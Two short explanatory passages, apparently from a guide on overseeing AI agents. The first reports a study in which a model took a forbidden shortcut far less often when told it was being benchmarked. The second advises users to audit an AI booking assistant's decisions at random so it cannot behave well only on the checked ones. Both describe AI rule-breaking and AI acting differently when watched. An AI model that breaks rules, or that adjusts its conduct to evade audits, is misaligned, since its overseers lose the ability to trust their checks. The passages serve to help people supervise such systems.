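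A general notice that behaviour is being measured could be enough to reduce rule-breaking, according to a smaller, tentative test in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

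The traveller can reduce this risk by choosing which decisions to check after the assistant has made them. An assistant that expects an audit but can't tell which bookings it will cover has to behave well on all of them to avoid being caught. Asking "Is this really the cheapest flight?" before a purchase tells the assistant that it is being checked and what the traveller is looking for. Checking three randomly chosen bookings from last month gives the assistant no advance warning, unless the traveller has put a reminder in the calendar it manages.
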